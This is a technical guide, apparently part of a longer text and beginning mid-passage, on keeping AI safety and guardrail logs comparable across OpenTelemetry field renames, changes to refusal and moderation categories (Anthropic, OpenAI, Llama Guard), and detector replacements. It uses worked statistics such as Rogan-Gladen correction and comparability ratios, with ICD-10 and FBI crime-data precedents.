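Only the last figure is correct. Adding the first two results counts LiteLLM's calls twice. Groves warns that mismatched names produce zeros on dashboards without an error, but a log with mixed names is more misleading because 400,000 is a believable number. If the shop then switched its Python services to the new names one at a time, a chart based on the old name would decline gradually, which could be mistaken for a loss of customers.

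A query that uses the correct field name still fails if the values differ. OpenLIT writes the new field but uses `xai` instead of `x_ai`, and `gemini` instead of `gcp.gemini`. Spring AI writes numbers as text, so "9" sorts after "10". An alarm for calls that use too many tokens could therefore go off for a short reply and miss a long one.

Groves also found that duplicate events can occur without a planned changeover. Pydantic AI and some other frameworks now produce OpenTelemetry records themselves. If a developer also installs a library that wraps the framework, each call may produce two records, and a chart of token use would show twice the real amount.

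OpenInference's and Langfuse's adapters can also remove information, because they convert standard `gen_ai` fields from other software into their own names and drop the originals. A field's old and new standard names may then both be missing from the log, even though the framework wrote one of them. According to Datadog, the Collector gained a component in May 2026 that converts OpenInference's and OpenLLMetry's names to the standard ones, so teams don't have to change their applications.

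Groves calls the ranking personal, and the slides don't give the version of every library, so some entries are probably out of date. The slides are a good reason to inspect a raw record from each service before writing a query. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool can compare these records with the official definitions.

New code can also bring back old names. Groves warns that AI models asked to write instrumentation tend to reproduce the names from before version 1.37, because most existing code uses them. A developer might reintroduce a retired field this way without knowing it ever existed, so the shop has to enforce its reservation with an automatic check instead of relying on a line in a document.

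### The earlier HTTP migration

OpenTelemetry had already been through a similar change with its HTTP fields. On January 30, 2023, a working group began meeting three times a week to settle the remaining issues, which it expected to take six weeks. OpenTelemetry's *Final push to HTTP semantic convention stability* announced the plan, and the project declared the conventions stable later that year.

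Updating the libraries took much longer. OpenTelemetry's Ruby developers accepted a change by hannahramadan (2025) on August 7, 2025, two and a half years after the meetings began. The change added the opt-in setting to the instrumentation for HTTPX, a library for making web requests.

Unlike the AI plan, the HTTP plan let developers receive both the old and the stable names by setting the same environment variable to `http/dup`. They could then switch to `http` for the stable names alone. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic convention stability migration* also requires maintainers to support a library's existing major version, at least with security fixes, for six months after the library starts writing both sets of names.

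Support for this option was uneven. The library for Microsoft's ASP.NET Core offered it from version 1.5.1-beta.1 to 1.6.0-beta.3, according to a compatibility table from Honeycomb, another monitoring company. From the next release candidate onward, the library wrote only the new names. A team that skipped those beta versions would have gone straight from the old names to the new ones.

Writing both names also couldn't solve every problem, because many of the changes went beyond names:

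| Old field or metric | New field or metric | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| `http.method` | `http.request.method` | By default, only nine common methods keep their names; the rest become `_OTHER` |
| `http.target` | `url.path` and `url.query` | One field became two |
| `http.client.duration` | `http.client.request.duration` | Milliseconds became seconds |
| `net.protocol.version` | `network.protocol.version` | `2.0` became `2` |

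If a security team had an alarm for an unusual request method, they would have had to change the field name and also make the alarm check a third field, `http.request.method_original`. Honeycomb's *Action Recommended* warned customers that after an update, alerts might go off unexpectedly or fail to go off when they should. The exit test for step 3 therefore has to compare results, not just confirm that the new query runs.

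Services that upgraded at different times caused the same partial counts as the AI libraries do now. Honeycomb describes a Python service that still writes the old names after other services have changed. A reliability measure based on either name alone covers only some of the traffic.

The AI migration is harder to finish than the HTTP one because it has no stable version to move to. OpenTelemetry's HTTP guide says the opt-in variable is only for moving from experimental conventions to their first stable version, yet the AI conventions use it to switch between experimental versions. OpenTelemetry's *HTTP semantic conventions declared stable* said the project intended to use a similar plan for other conventions. A team that adopts the current AI names should expect at least one more changeover, perhaps with dual emission next time.

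The shop can limit the effect on its alarms by translating outside names in one place. A small program reads whichever provider field a library wrote, corrects values such as `xai`, and stores the result in the shop's own `provider` field. When OpenTelemetry changes a name again, the shop updates this program instead of every query.

### Files that translate between versions

OpenTelemetry had planned to automate this kind of translation with *Telemetry Schemas*. A producer attaches a schema address to its telemetry. The address ends in a version number and leads to a file that lists the changes between versions. A consumer compares the producer's version with the one it expects and applies the changes in between, one version at a time.

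For the provider field, an entry in such a file could look like this:

```yaml
versions:
  1.37.0:
    all:
      changes:
        - rename_attributes:
            attribute_map:
              gen_ai.system: gen_ai.provider.name
```

A program could apply the entry forwards to update an old record, or backwards to make a new record readable by an old dashboard. Backward translation fails if two old fields became one, because the new field alone doesn't show which of them supplied the value. In the HTTP migration, for example, `client.address` replaced `http.client_ip`, but it could also take its value from `net.sock.peer.addr` when `http.client_ip` was unknown.

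OpenTelemetry's *Schema File Format 1.1.0* supports few changes beyond renaming fields, events and metrics. It can split one metric into several, but it can't convert a value from `xai` to `x_ai`, convert milliseconds to seconds, or replace several message events with a list. Automatically translating the provider field would therefore give the right name but the wrong value for xAI.

The Collector's schema processor applies these files. In migration mode, it writes both the old and new names, so a team can carry out step 2 without changing its applications. Honeycomb recommends checking every alert and saved query before turning this mode off. It also warns that the processor is still in alpha and leaves records without a schema address unchanged. A team could therefore turn the processor on, see no errors and still have untranslated records.

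Few people seem to have used the files. lmolkova (2023), an OpenTelemetry contributor, reported concerns that most users would not use schema translation and would be unhappy if common HTTP fields changed. Three years later, the project accepted a new schema format and decided to retire the translation files. *Semantic Convention Schema v2* explains that adoption was limited, that the files didn't cover many real upgrades, and that the project had no good way to test them.

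Under the new format, a schema address points to a complete list of definitions instead of a list of changes. To translate between two versions, a consumer can use Weaver to compare the lists, which took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds in the developers' trials. Software written for the old files won't recognise the new ones. The schema processor gained support for the new format in June 2026.

Teams can't yet rely on this for the AI fields, because the new repository's introduction page still gave the schema address as "TODO" in mid-2026. Even a working comparison would list only differences in the published definitions, so OpenLIT's incorrect values wouldn't appear. The shop therefore keeps its own table of old names, new names and changed values in version control. Before each library upgrade, it runs the translation program on stored records from every service and checks that each call still has exactly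 one provider.

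## Adding a new intervention or harm category

A table can map a renamed field's old name to its new one because both refer to the same thing. A new intervention has no older name to map. A new harm category can be even harder to handle, because it may include events previously counted under another category.

### Beyond allow and block

Current systems can do far more than allow or block, and some of their interventions leave almost no trace in a log.

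Several of Anthropic's models run with safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a classifier declines a request, the developer receives a response with `stop_reason` set to `refusal` and a category such as `cyber` or `bio` beneath it. The response has the ordinary success code, 200, so a monitor that counts errors will miss it.

A developer can also have the API retry a declined request on another model. If that model answers, `stop_reason` is `end_turn`, the usual value for a finished answer, and the refusal details are empty. For about an hour afterwards, the API normally sends messages in the same conversation straight to the substitute model.

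Suppose classifiers decline 300 of the returns agent's requests a day, and the shop then turns retries on. The substitute answers 270 of those requests, and the other 30 fall into a category for which Anthropic recommends no substitute. Each of the 270 conversations continues for two more messages, so the substitute also answers 540 messages that no classifier declined.

| What the shop counts | Without retries | With retries |
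|---|---|---|
| Responses with `refusal` | 300 | 30 |
| Requests that a classifier declined | 300 | 300 |
| Messages that the substitute model answered | 0 | 810 |

A chart of refusals shows a 90% drop, although the classifiers declined as many requests as before. The shop has to calculate the second row by adding the number of refusals to the number of responses that contain a `fallback` block, which marks the switch between models. The 540 later messages have no such block, so the third row comes from a list of attempts in the usage data.

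The number of refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. If the substitute model is overloaded, the API skips it and returns the original refusal, so a busy sales day could raise the count from 30 back towards 300. The `recommended_model` field helps identify these cases because it contains a suggested model only when the API skipped one.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes two other kinds of refusal. A failed input check produces a 400 error, and a model that declines on its own writes an ordinary reply. However, a billing guide Anthropic published earlier in 2026 gave `refusal` as the stop reason for the model's own refusals too. A team should therefore trigger each kind in a test and check the raw records.

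Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase a message that causes a refusal, or clear the conversation history, because the model will otherwise keep refusing. An application that skips this step can log several refusals for one bad message, so the team should count the conversations that contain refusals as well as the refusals themselves.

A classifier can also stop an agent partway through a task. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn leaves the session idle, and the stop reason can still be `end_turn`, so the stopped agent may look like one that finished its work. The query also has to check the separate refusal details, although Anthropic warns that these can be empty.

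Partial answers are harder to count. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. That works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person could be planning a celebration or building explosives.

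With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy permits, which may be a general explanation without usable detail. OpenAI reports that this made the models safer and considerably more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. But the model writes the partial answer itself, so the log may record it as an ordinary reply. A team that switched from o3 to GPT-5 could see refusals fall and would have to label a sample of replies to tell whether the new model was more permissive.

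Some interventions apply to more than one request. Under OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly exceeds a risk threshold receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. For the shop, this one intervention could stop up to a million requests a day, so the log needs a field for each intervention's scope: a request, a conversation, a user or an organisation. OpenAI also holds some requests for an additional automated check, which an outside developer might notice only as a slow response.

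Some actions wait for human approval. If the returns agent pauses before a large refund, the reviewer's decision gets its own linked record, as in the shop's guardrail log. The log also needs a value for requests that expire before anyone answers. Otherwise, an expired request looks the same as one that is still waiting.

### The draft OpenTelemetry record

With a shared format, teams would not each have to interpret these signals separately. In December 2025, pull request 3233 proposed one for OpenTelemetry, with an operation named `apply_guardrail`. Microsoft has built a similar record into its telemetry library.

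Microsoft's record identifies the guardrail and what it checked, such as the input to a model. It lists any number of findings, each with a risk category, a severity and a score. The decision is separate from the findings and can include a written reason. In Microsoft's example, a finding of hate speech with a score of 0.95 leads to a decision of `DENY`. Two optional fields can hold the text before and after the guardrail processed it.

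Each guardrail record belongs under the model call or tool call it protects, and when several guardrails run in a row, each produces its own record. This suits the shop's design, which also separates observations from decisions. However, the record has no dedicated place for what happened next, such as a switch to another model or a wait for approval.

OpenTelemetry had not added the draft's `apply_guardrail` operation to its official list by April 2026. Software can write `apply_guardrail` as a custom value, but other tools may not recognise it. OpenTelemetry has moved its AI definitions to a new repository, so a change to the old repository would not reach the current definitions unless someone copied it to the new one.

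Microsoft writes each finding as an event named `microsoft.security.finding`. The company prefix prevents a naming conflict if OpenTelemetry later adopts a different definition. The shop can read these events with the translation program it already uses for provider names, and keep its own field names in its log.

### How Llama Guard's codes changed meaning

Llama Guard is a series of Meta models that classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. For unsafe text, the model also returns codes for the categories it found, such as `S1,S2`. Meta's *Llama Guard 2* lists 11 categories, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 14 that Llama Guard 3 and 4 use.

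| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 to S4 | Violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation | The same |
| S5 | Specialized advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialized advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Self-harm |
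| S12 | None | Sexual content |
| S13 | None | Elections |
| S14 | None | Code interpreter abuse |

Meta inserted defamation as S5 and moved every later category down one place, so seven codes changed meaning. The definitions of the 11 older categories stayed the same. If Meta had added defamation at the end, every old code would have kept its meaning.

Suppose the shop had used Llama Guard 2 to find customers who might harm themselves, with an alert to trained staff for every S10. It then upgrades to Llama Guard 3, and the messages and the model's judgments stay the same:

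| Query | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 600 cases of specialized advice | 5 cases of defamation |
| S10 | 40 cases of self-harm | 90 cases of hate |
| S11 | 25 cases of sexual content | 40 cases of self-harm |

The S5 chart falls by 99%, as if the assistant had almost stopped giving medical advice. S10 alerts more than double, as if many more customers were in distress, but the staff receive 90 hateful messages and none of the 40 from people who may need help. The logs still pass a format check because S5, S10 and S11 are valid in both versions.

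The 11-code list now matters mainly for old logs. Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as a drop-in replacement for the 8B and 11B sizes of Llama Guard 3. Both versions use the same list, so the codes don't change in that upgrade. Llama Guard 3 also remains in use. In August 2026, Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* listed version 3 as supported and version 4, whose image processing needs extra software, as deliberately excluded.

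Other companies use the same style of code for different lists. In an NVIDIA guard model with 23 categories, S5 means controlled substances and S10 means harassment. Developers can replace Meta's list with their own, because the list is part of the text they send to the model. The shop should therefore store the list's name and version with each code, as in `llama-guard-3/S10`, and keep a copy of the list it sent.

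Category names aren't a safe substitute for codes because they vary between sources. S3 is "Sex Crimes" in Meta's prompt instructions but "Sex-Related Crimes" in *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue page for the same model. Searching the comma-separated output for codes can also give wrong results. A search for exactly `S10` misses `S10,S11`, and a search for text containing `S1` also finds S10 to S14. The shop avoids both mistakes by splitting the output into a list before storing it.

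### OpenAI's moderation categories

OpenAI offers developers a moderation service that scores text and images for harmful content. OpenAI says the first version covered sexual, hateful and violent content, and self-harm. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) announced two new categories: `illicit`, for advice on wrongdoing such as shoplifting, and `illicit/violent`. OpenAI's current guide lists both among its 13 categories.

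The new categories did not change the existing names, so a query for `violence` kept working. But the service also returns an overall field named `flagged`. A question about shoplifting that matched none of the earlier categories can now set this field to `true`, so the total number of flagged messages may rise even if user behavior has not changed.

*Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post in OpenAI's developer forum, reported that the service returned the `illicit` category only if the request named the new model. Otherwise, the Python library, which already had the field, filled it with null. A program that treated null as "not illicit" would have reported zero illicit cases even though the service had not checked for them.

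The same release also changed what the scores for existing categories meant. OpenAI recalibrated the scores to match the probability of a violation more closely, so a threshold of 0.8 could select different messages after the release than before it. Six existing categories, including `violence`, began to cover images. The other categories return a score of 0 for an image without text, so a photograph of a hateful symbol gets 0 for `hate` because the model didn't assess it for hate. The field `category_applied_input_types` lists the input types each score covers, so the shop should store it.

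OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that thresholds may need adjusting. The name `omni-moderation-latest` doesn't identify a fixed model, so the shop can't use it as a detector version. The shop could instead run its 500 labelled texts through the service every day and investigate when the scores shift.

OpenAI notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so a count of correctly flagged replies can still include harmless ones. If a check fails and returns an error instead of scores, the shop should record the result as `not_evaluated`.

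Anthropic's refusal categories have changed too. The June 2026 edition of its *Refusals and fallback* listed four. By November, Anthropic had added `general_harms`, for policy areas outside those four, and a `trigger` field that gives the reason for each switch to another model. Some refusals now labeled `general_harms` may previously have had no category.

| Change | Effect on existing queries |
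|---|---|
| Anthropic adds the `trigger` field | None, if readers ignore unknown fields |
| OpenAI adds `illicit` | Older categories keep their meaning, but the total may rise |
| Anthropic adds `general_harms` | The count of refusals without a category may fall |
| OpenAI recalibrates scores | A fixed threshold selects different messages |
| OpenAI adds images to existing categories | Counts may rise even if the text is the same |
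| Meta inserts defamation as S5 | Seven codes return the wrong category |

The first change is purely additive. Adding `illicit` and `general_harms` leaves each existing named category unchanged but alters the total and the remainder.

### Adding a value without breaking the old ones

The shop adds a field named `outcome`, with five permitted values, above the more detailed `action_taken`. Most charts and alarms use `outcome`, so they keep working when the shop adds a new kind of intervention to `action_taken`.

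| `outcome` | Meaning | Values of `action_taken` |
|---|---|---|
| `completed` | The answer or action went ahead unchanged | `none` |
| `changed` | The customer received an altered or substitute answer | `rewrite`, `warn`, `partial_answer`, `other_model` |
| `stopped` | The system refused or ended the activity | `block`, `end_conversation`, `suspend_user` |
| `held` | The request is waiting for a check or a person | `human_review`, `pause_agent`, `extra_check` |
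| `unknown` | Nobody has classified this action yet | Any other value |

Four rules apply to every new intervention or category.

1. **Place it under an existing outcome.** A sixth outcome would break any query that expects five, so the shop would treat it as a breaking change.

2. **Give it a new code.** As with retired field names, the shop never reuses an old one. Position in a list has no meaning, so a new category can appear anywhere on a dashboard without changing the stored codes.

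3. **Send unrecognised values to `unknown`, and set an alarm on their share.** The original value stays in `action_taken`, so the team can classify it later. Until then, the record counts as an intervention.

4. **Publish a new version of the crosswalk.** A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one classification to those of another. Each version names the two policy versions it connects, and any report that uses it gives its number.

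Suppose a release sends 900 requests a day to a more cautious model instead of blocking them, but the team forgets to add `other_model` to the table. The log then records those requests as `unknown`. They are only 0.09% of all requests, which an operator could easily overlook, but 7.2% of the day's 12,500 interventions. The shop therefore measures `unknown` records as a share of interventions and sets the alarm at 1%, or 125 a day.

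An empty value from a provider needs its own label. Anthropic describes a missing refusal category as a normal, permanent value, so the shop stores it as `uncategorised`. If these refusals went into `unknown`, the alarm might go off every day, and engineers would learn to ignore it.

### A crosswalk for a split category

Version 16 of the shop's policy replaces `violence` with three categories: threats, graphic content and weapons. To build the crosswalk, reviewers reread 1,000 events that the guardrail had labelled `violence` under version 15 and gave each a main category under the new definitions.

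| Category in version 15 | Category in version 16 | Events | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| `violence` | `threats` | 600 | 60% |
| `violence` | `graphic_content` | 250 | 25% |
| `violence` | `weapons` | 150 | 15% |

The shop can add up the counts for the new categories to get a total for the old `violence` category. If the first month under version 16 has 700 threats, 200 cases of graphic content and 300 involving weapons, the total is 1,200, provided that each event has only one category. If 80 events are both threats and weapons cases, they appear twice in the sum, and the correct total is 1,120. The query should therefore count distinct `event_id` values.

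The sum also assumes that the new categories contain nothing from outside the old one. Suppose version 16 moves questions about replica guns from `restricted_goods` to `weapons`, and these make up 50 of the month's cases. Adding all weapons cases to `violence` would then include 50 events that version 15 counted elsewhere. The shop can prevent this by giving replica guns their own code beneath `weapons` and mapping that code back to `restricted_goods`. (Whether both versions catch the same share of violent messages is a separate question, which needs both guardrails to judge the same cases.)

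The shop can't split old data by arithmetic alone, because a record that contains only `violence` doesn't show which kind it was. For an earlier month with 800 such events, the shop could apply the shares from the crosswalk and estimate 480 threats, 200 cases of graphic content and 120 involving weapons. This assumes the mix was the same in both periods. If customers had been discussing a newly released horror game that month, graphic content might have made up 40% of the events, or 320, and the estimate of 200 would be 120 too low.

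A small sample adds uncertainty. If the reviewers had read only 100 randomly chosen events and found 15 that involved weapons, the 95% margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The estimate for the earlier month would range from roughly 64 to 176 weapons cases, which is too wide to detect a modest rise.

Relabelling avoids the assumption about the mix. The shop keeps the text of interventions for six months, so reviewers can read the 800 messages again, or a random sample from that month. At one minute each, all 800 would take about 13 hours. A new classifier could relabel them much faster, but reviewers should first check its labels on a sample, because its mistakes would become part of the history.

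An investigator looking into one customer's case also needs that customer's records relabelled, because a 60% share of threats doesn't show whether that customer made one. Like any later judgment, the new label goes in its own linked record.

The shop deletes the text after six months, leaving only the estimate. Before then, it should relabel a sample from each month, and it should mark any estimated split as an estimate on its charts. For trends that go back further, it can keep using the combined `violence` total.

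## Comparing rates before and after a guardrail changes

A crosswalk can match the categories of two policies, but it can't correct for a new detector that finds more or fewer violations than the old one. Suppose the shop had kept its first guardrail, which flagged 12,000 of 1,000,000 requests a day (1.2%), and replaced only the detector inside it.

### What a flag rate measures

The number of flags depends on how much harm there is and on two properties of the detector. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that it leaves alone. The old detector has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.995, and the new one has 0.90 and 0.994. If 8,805 requests a day are harmful (0.88%), the two detectors produce these counts:

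| Requests per day | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 7,044 | 7,925 |
| Harmless but flagged | 4,956 | 5,947 |
| All flags | 12,000 | 13,872 |
| Flag rate | 1.20% | 1.39% |

The flag rate rises by 16% although customer behavior has not changed. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by more than 100 to 1, so more than 40% of the flags in each column are wrong even though both specificities look nearly perfect.

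In practice the shop sees only the flag rate and has to work backwards. The table follows this relation:

```text
flag rate = sensitivity × true rate
          + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)
```

The first line gives the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct disease surveys for imperfect tests:

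```text
true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

For the old detector, this is 0.007 divided by 0.795, or 0.88%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the formula fails if a detector flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, because the denominator is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which applies the formula to AI models that grade other models' output, warns that the result is unstable when the denominator is small.

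The shop's denominator is large, but its harm rate is so low that a small error in the assumed specificity would greatly change the estimate. Suppose reviewers tested the old detector on 1,000 harmless texts and it wrongly flagged five. The 95% interval for its false-flag rate would run from about 0.16% to 1.16%. The true rate of harm could then be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.3%, even if the shop knew the sensitivity exactly.

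Published studies have had the same problem with corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether AI systems recommended items that were missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the study estimated specificity from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. The model's specificity was 0.968, so the study set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar. With that specificity, the shop could learn nothing from a flag rate of 1.2%.

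The interval published with a corrected rate should account for uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. Rogan and Gladen's original interval does this but performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a newer interval and a way to choose the labelled examples that narrows the interval. The reviewers should also label the texts without seeing the detector's verdict, because seeing it pulls them towards agreeing with it. The labelling form in the catalogue study displayed the verdict.

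### Running both detectors on the same requests

If the shop only wants to know how far the new detector moved the flag rate, it can avoid most of this labelling by running both detectors on the same random sample of requests, a procedure called double running. The new detector runs in shadow mode, so the old one still makes the decisions. Both must receive the assistant's draft before the guardrail rewrites it.

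This is the result for 20,000 requests:

| | New detector flags | New detector doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector flags | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| Old detector doesn't flag | 100 | 19,660 | 19,760 |
| Total | 300 | 19,700 | 20,000 |

The comparability ratio is the count under the new method divided by the count under the old method for the same cases, here 300 / 240 = 1.25. The sample has to include requests that the old detector allowed. If the shop had tested the new detector only on the 240 requests the old one flagged, it would have counted 200 flags and concluded that the new detector flags fewer requests.

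Another sample of 20,000 would give a slightly different ratio. The shop can calculate a 95% interval in five steps:

1. Take the natural logarithm of the ratio, because the possible errors are more symmetrical on that scale. The logarithm of 1.25 is 0.2231.
2. Add the uncertainty of the two counts: 1/300 + 1/240 = 0.00750.
3. Subtract the part that the counts share. A sample that happens to contain more of the 200 requests flagged by both detectors raises both counts and hardly changes the ratio. The amount is 2 × 200 / (300 × 240) = 0.00556.
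4. Take the square root of the remaining 0.00194, which gives a standard error of 0.0441.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors (0.0864) below and above 0.2231, and convert the results back from logarithms. The interval is 1.15 to 1.36.

Steps 2 and 3 simplify to 140 / (300 × 240), where 140 is the number of requests on which the detectors disagree. The ratio is more precise when the detectors agree more often. If the shop had run each detector on its own sample of 20,000 and found the same totals, the interval would have been about 1.06 to 1.48.

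The calculation treats the 20,000 requests as independent. If one persistent customer sent 50 of the 140 disputed requests, the real uncertainty would be larger. The study of AI reviewers had a similar problem, because many of its pairs came from the same paper. To see how much the result varied, it repeatedly drew random sets of whole papers instead of single pairs. The shop could likewise draw random sets of customers, with all of each customer's requests, instead of single requests.

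After the switch, the new detector flags 1.41% of a day's requests. A chart joining this figure to the old 1.2% would show a rise of almost 18%. Dividing by 1.25 gives 1.13% on the old basis, and dividing by the ends of its interval gives a range of 1.03% to 1.23%. The old rate of 1.2% lies inside that range, so the data show neither a fall nor an 18% rise.

The Rogan-Gladen formula instead suggests a slight increase. With the new detector's error rates, an observed rate of 1.41% implies a true rate of 0.91%, up from 0.88%. The error rates also predicted a comparability ratio of 1.16, near the bottom of the measured interval. The two methods are compatible, but neither is precise enough to show whether such a small change is an increase or a decrease.

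With a larger sample of 80,000 requests and the same ratio, the range would narrow to between 1.08% and 1.18%, which would be evidence of a fall. The shop should decide on the sample size before the switch, since a vendor may withdraw the old detector soon afterwards.

### Death statistics and ICD-10

Official statisticians have used double running for decades. In 1999 the United States began to classify deaths under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which increased the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000 and changed some rules for choosing the underlying cause of a death. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10* (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) describes how US statisticians measured the effect by taking death certificates from 1996 that already had ICD-9 codes and coding them again under ICD-10. The preliminary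 results covered 1,852,671 of that year's 2,314,690 deaths.

| Cause of death | Preliminary ratio | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.70 | Pneumonia more often counts as a consequence of another illness |
| Heart disease | 0.99 | Cardiac arrest gives way to a more specific cause on the certificate |
| Septicemia | 1.19 | It takes precedence over pneumonia, and now includes septic shock |
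| Alzheimer's disease | 1.55 | It includes diagnoses that ICD-9 classified as presenile dementia |

Influenza and pneumonia caused 91,871 deaths in 1998 under the old rules and 63,686 in 1999 under the new ones, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Multiplying the 1998 figure by the unrounded ratio, 0.6982, gives 64,144 deaths under the new rules, so the real fall was about 0.7%. Without the double coding, a health official could have attributed the apparent drop of about 28,000 deaths to a vaccination campaign.

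Cases can move into and out of a category even when its ratio is 1. Both revisions assigned 9,521 of the deaths to kidney cancer, but the ratio has a standard error of 0.0022, which would be zero if they were the same deaths. By the shop's formula, this error implies that roughly 400 deaths moved into or out of the category, in equal numbers each way. An investigator who follows individual cases needs the full table of old and new codes as well as the ratio.

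The comparability ratio for Alzheimer's disease was out of date before anyone could use it. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths that ICD-9 classified as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, and ICD-10 classifies nearly all such deaths as Alzheimer's disease. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the ratio would have been at least 1.69 with 1998 data and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 with 1999 data. The final figure on the CDC's *Comparability ratio* page is 1.5812, so anyone who applies it to 1998 deaths probably still underestimates the effect of the switch to ICD-10.

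The ratios also reflected errors in the coding software. Part of the 17% drop in viral hepatitis came from mistakes in the software's decision tables, which the statisticians planned to correct. A correction like that creates another small break, as would happen if the shop measured a ratio and then fixed a bug in the new detector.

Recoding requires the original input. The statisticians left out about 40,000 certificates because the files the software read still contained a provisional or incorrect cause of death. The shop deletes all text after 30 days, so it should run the old and new detectors on the same requests before then.

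### Crime statistics and the loss of coverage

The FBI changed how it collects crime statistics in 2021. Under the old Summary Reporting System, police generally reported only the most serious offence in an incident. The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) accepts up to ten offences per incident, so a robbery that ends in murder counts as both. Police chiefs worried that the switch would look like a rise in crime.

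To find out, the FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) took data from agencies that already used the new system and counted them under both sets of rules:

| Offence | Change under the new rules |
|---|---|
| Murder | 0.0% |
| Robbery | +0.6% |
| Aggravated assault | +1.2% |
| Rape | +2.2% |
| Larceny | +3.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | +4.5% |
| Burglary | −2.2% |

Burglary fell because a break-in at a storage facility now counts once, however many units the burglar opened. The new records contain enough detail to reproduce the old count, so these differences have no sampling error. The shop can use this method whenever only its counting rule changes, for example when it moves from one category per record to a list of categories.

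Participation was a much bigger problem than the rules. Police agencies had been able to report in either format since the late 1980s, but on January 1, 2021, the FBI stopped accepting the old one, and many agencies weren't ready. The old statistics had covered about 95% of the US population, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Generating National Estimates of Crime Using NIBRS Data* (2022). In 2021, coverage was 65.7%, according to the bureau's *NIBRS Estimation Project* page. The Marshall Project's *What Did FBI Data Say About Crime in 2021?* (2022) found that New York City and Los Angeles were both missing.

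The FBI initially said it would not compare 2021 with earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*. The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics later applied the new estimation method to the 2020 data as well, so that both years were estimated the same way. They added confidence intervals, which the old statistics lacked, and withheld estimates that were too imprecise. The FBI's *2021 Crime in the Nation Summary* (2022) put murders at 22,900, up 4.3% from 2020, and said the increase was not statistically significant.

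This was a sound way to handle the missing data, but it left the country unable to tell whether murder had risen. Accepting both formats for longer might have avoided that, though the agencies had already had about three decades to change. The shop could lose coverage in the same way if it introduced its new guardrail on the website before the phone app. If the app's customers trigger fewer flags, the overall rate will rise because their requests are missing. The shop should therefore publish every flag rate with the share of requests that the guardrail checked.

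### When a comparability ratio stops working

A ratio describes one mix of requests at one time. Suppose a tenth of the 20,000 requests were in Spanish, and the new detector is much better at Spanish than the old one:

| Language | Requests | Old flags | New flags | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18,000 | 200 | 220 | 1.10 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 40 | 80 | 2.00 |
| Both | 20,000 | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |

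If the shop expands in Mexico and Spanish grows to a fifth of the requests, the overall ratio rises to 1.38, although neither detector has changed. Differences of this size occurred in the catalogue study, where the AI judge's error rate was 2.3% on films, 7.5% on Yelp listings and 21.8% on Amazon products. CDC warns against applying its national ratios to groups defined by age, race or sex, because those groups may have a different mix of causes of death. The shop should calculate a ratio for each main language and category, and expect wider intervals. If both detectors flagged 38 of the Spanish requests, the interval for Spanish would be about 1.6 to 2.5.

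The amount of harm can change the ratio too. Suppose the new detector had a specificity of 0.998 instead of 0.994. It would flag 0.99% of requests, and the ratio would be 0.83. If the true rate of harm then doubled, the new detector would flag 1.78%. Dividing by 0.83 gives an estimate of about 2.16% for the old detector, which would have flagged only 1.90%. The earlier ratio exaggerates the increase because false flags, which the new detector mostly avoids, now make up a smaller share of all flags.

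Customers also adapt to a new guardrail, for example by telling others how to get around a block. The shop can keep the old detector running on a small sample for a few months after the switch and recalculate the ratio, but both detectors will be running on conversations that the new guardrail has influenced. To measure that influence, the shop would have to keep the old guardrail for a random 5% of customers and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, which is hard to justify if the old guardrail misses serious harm.

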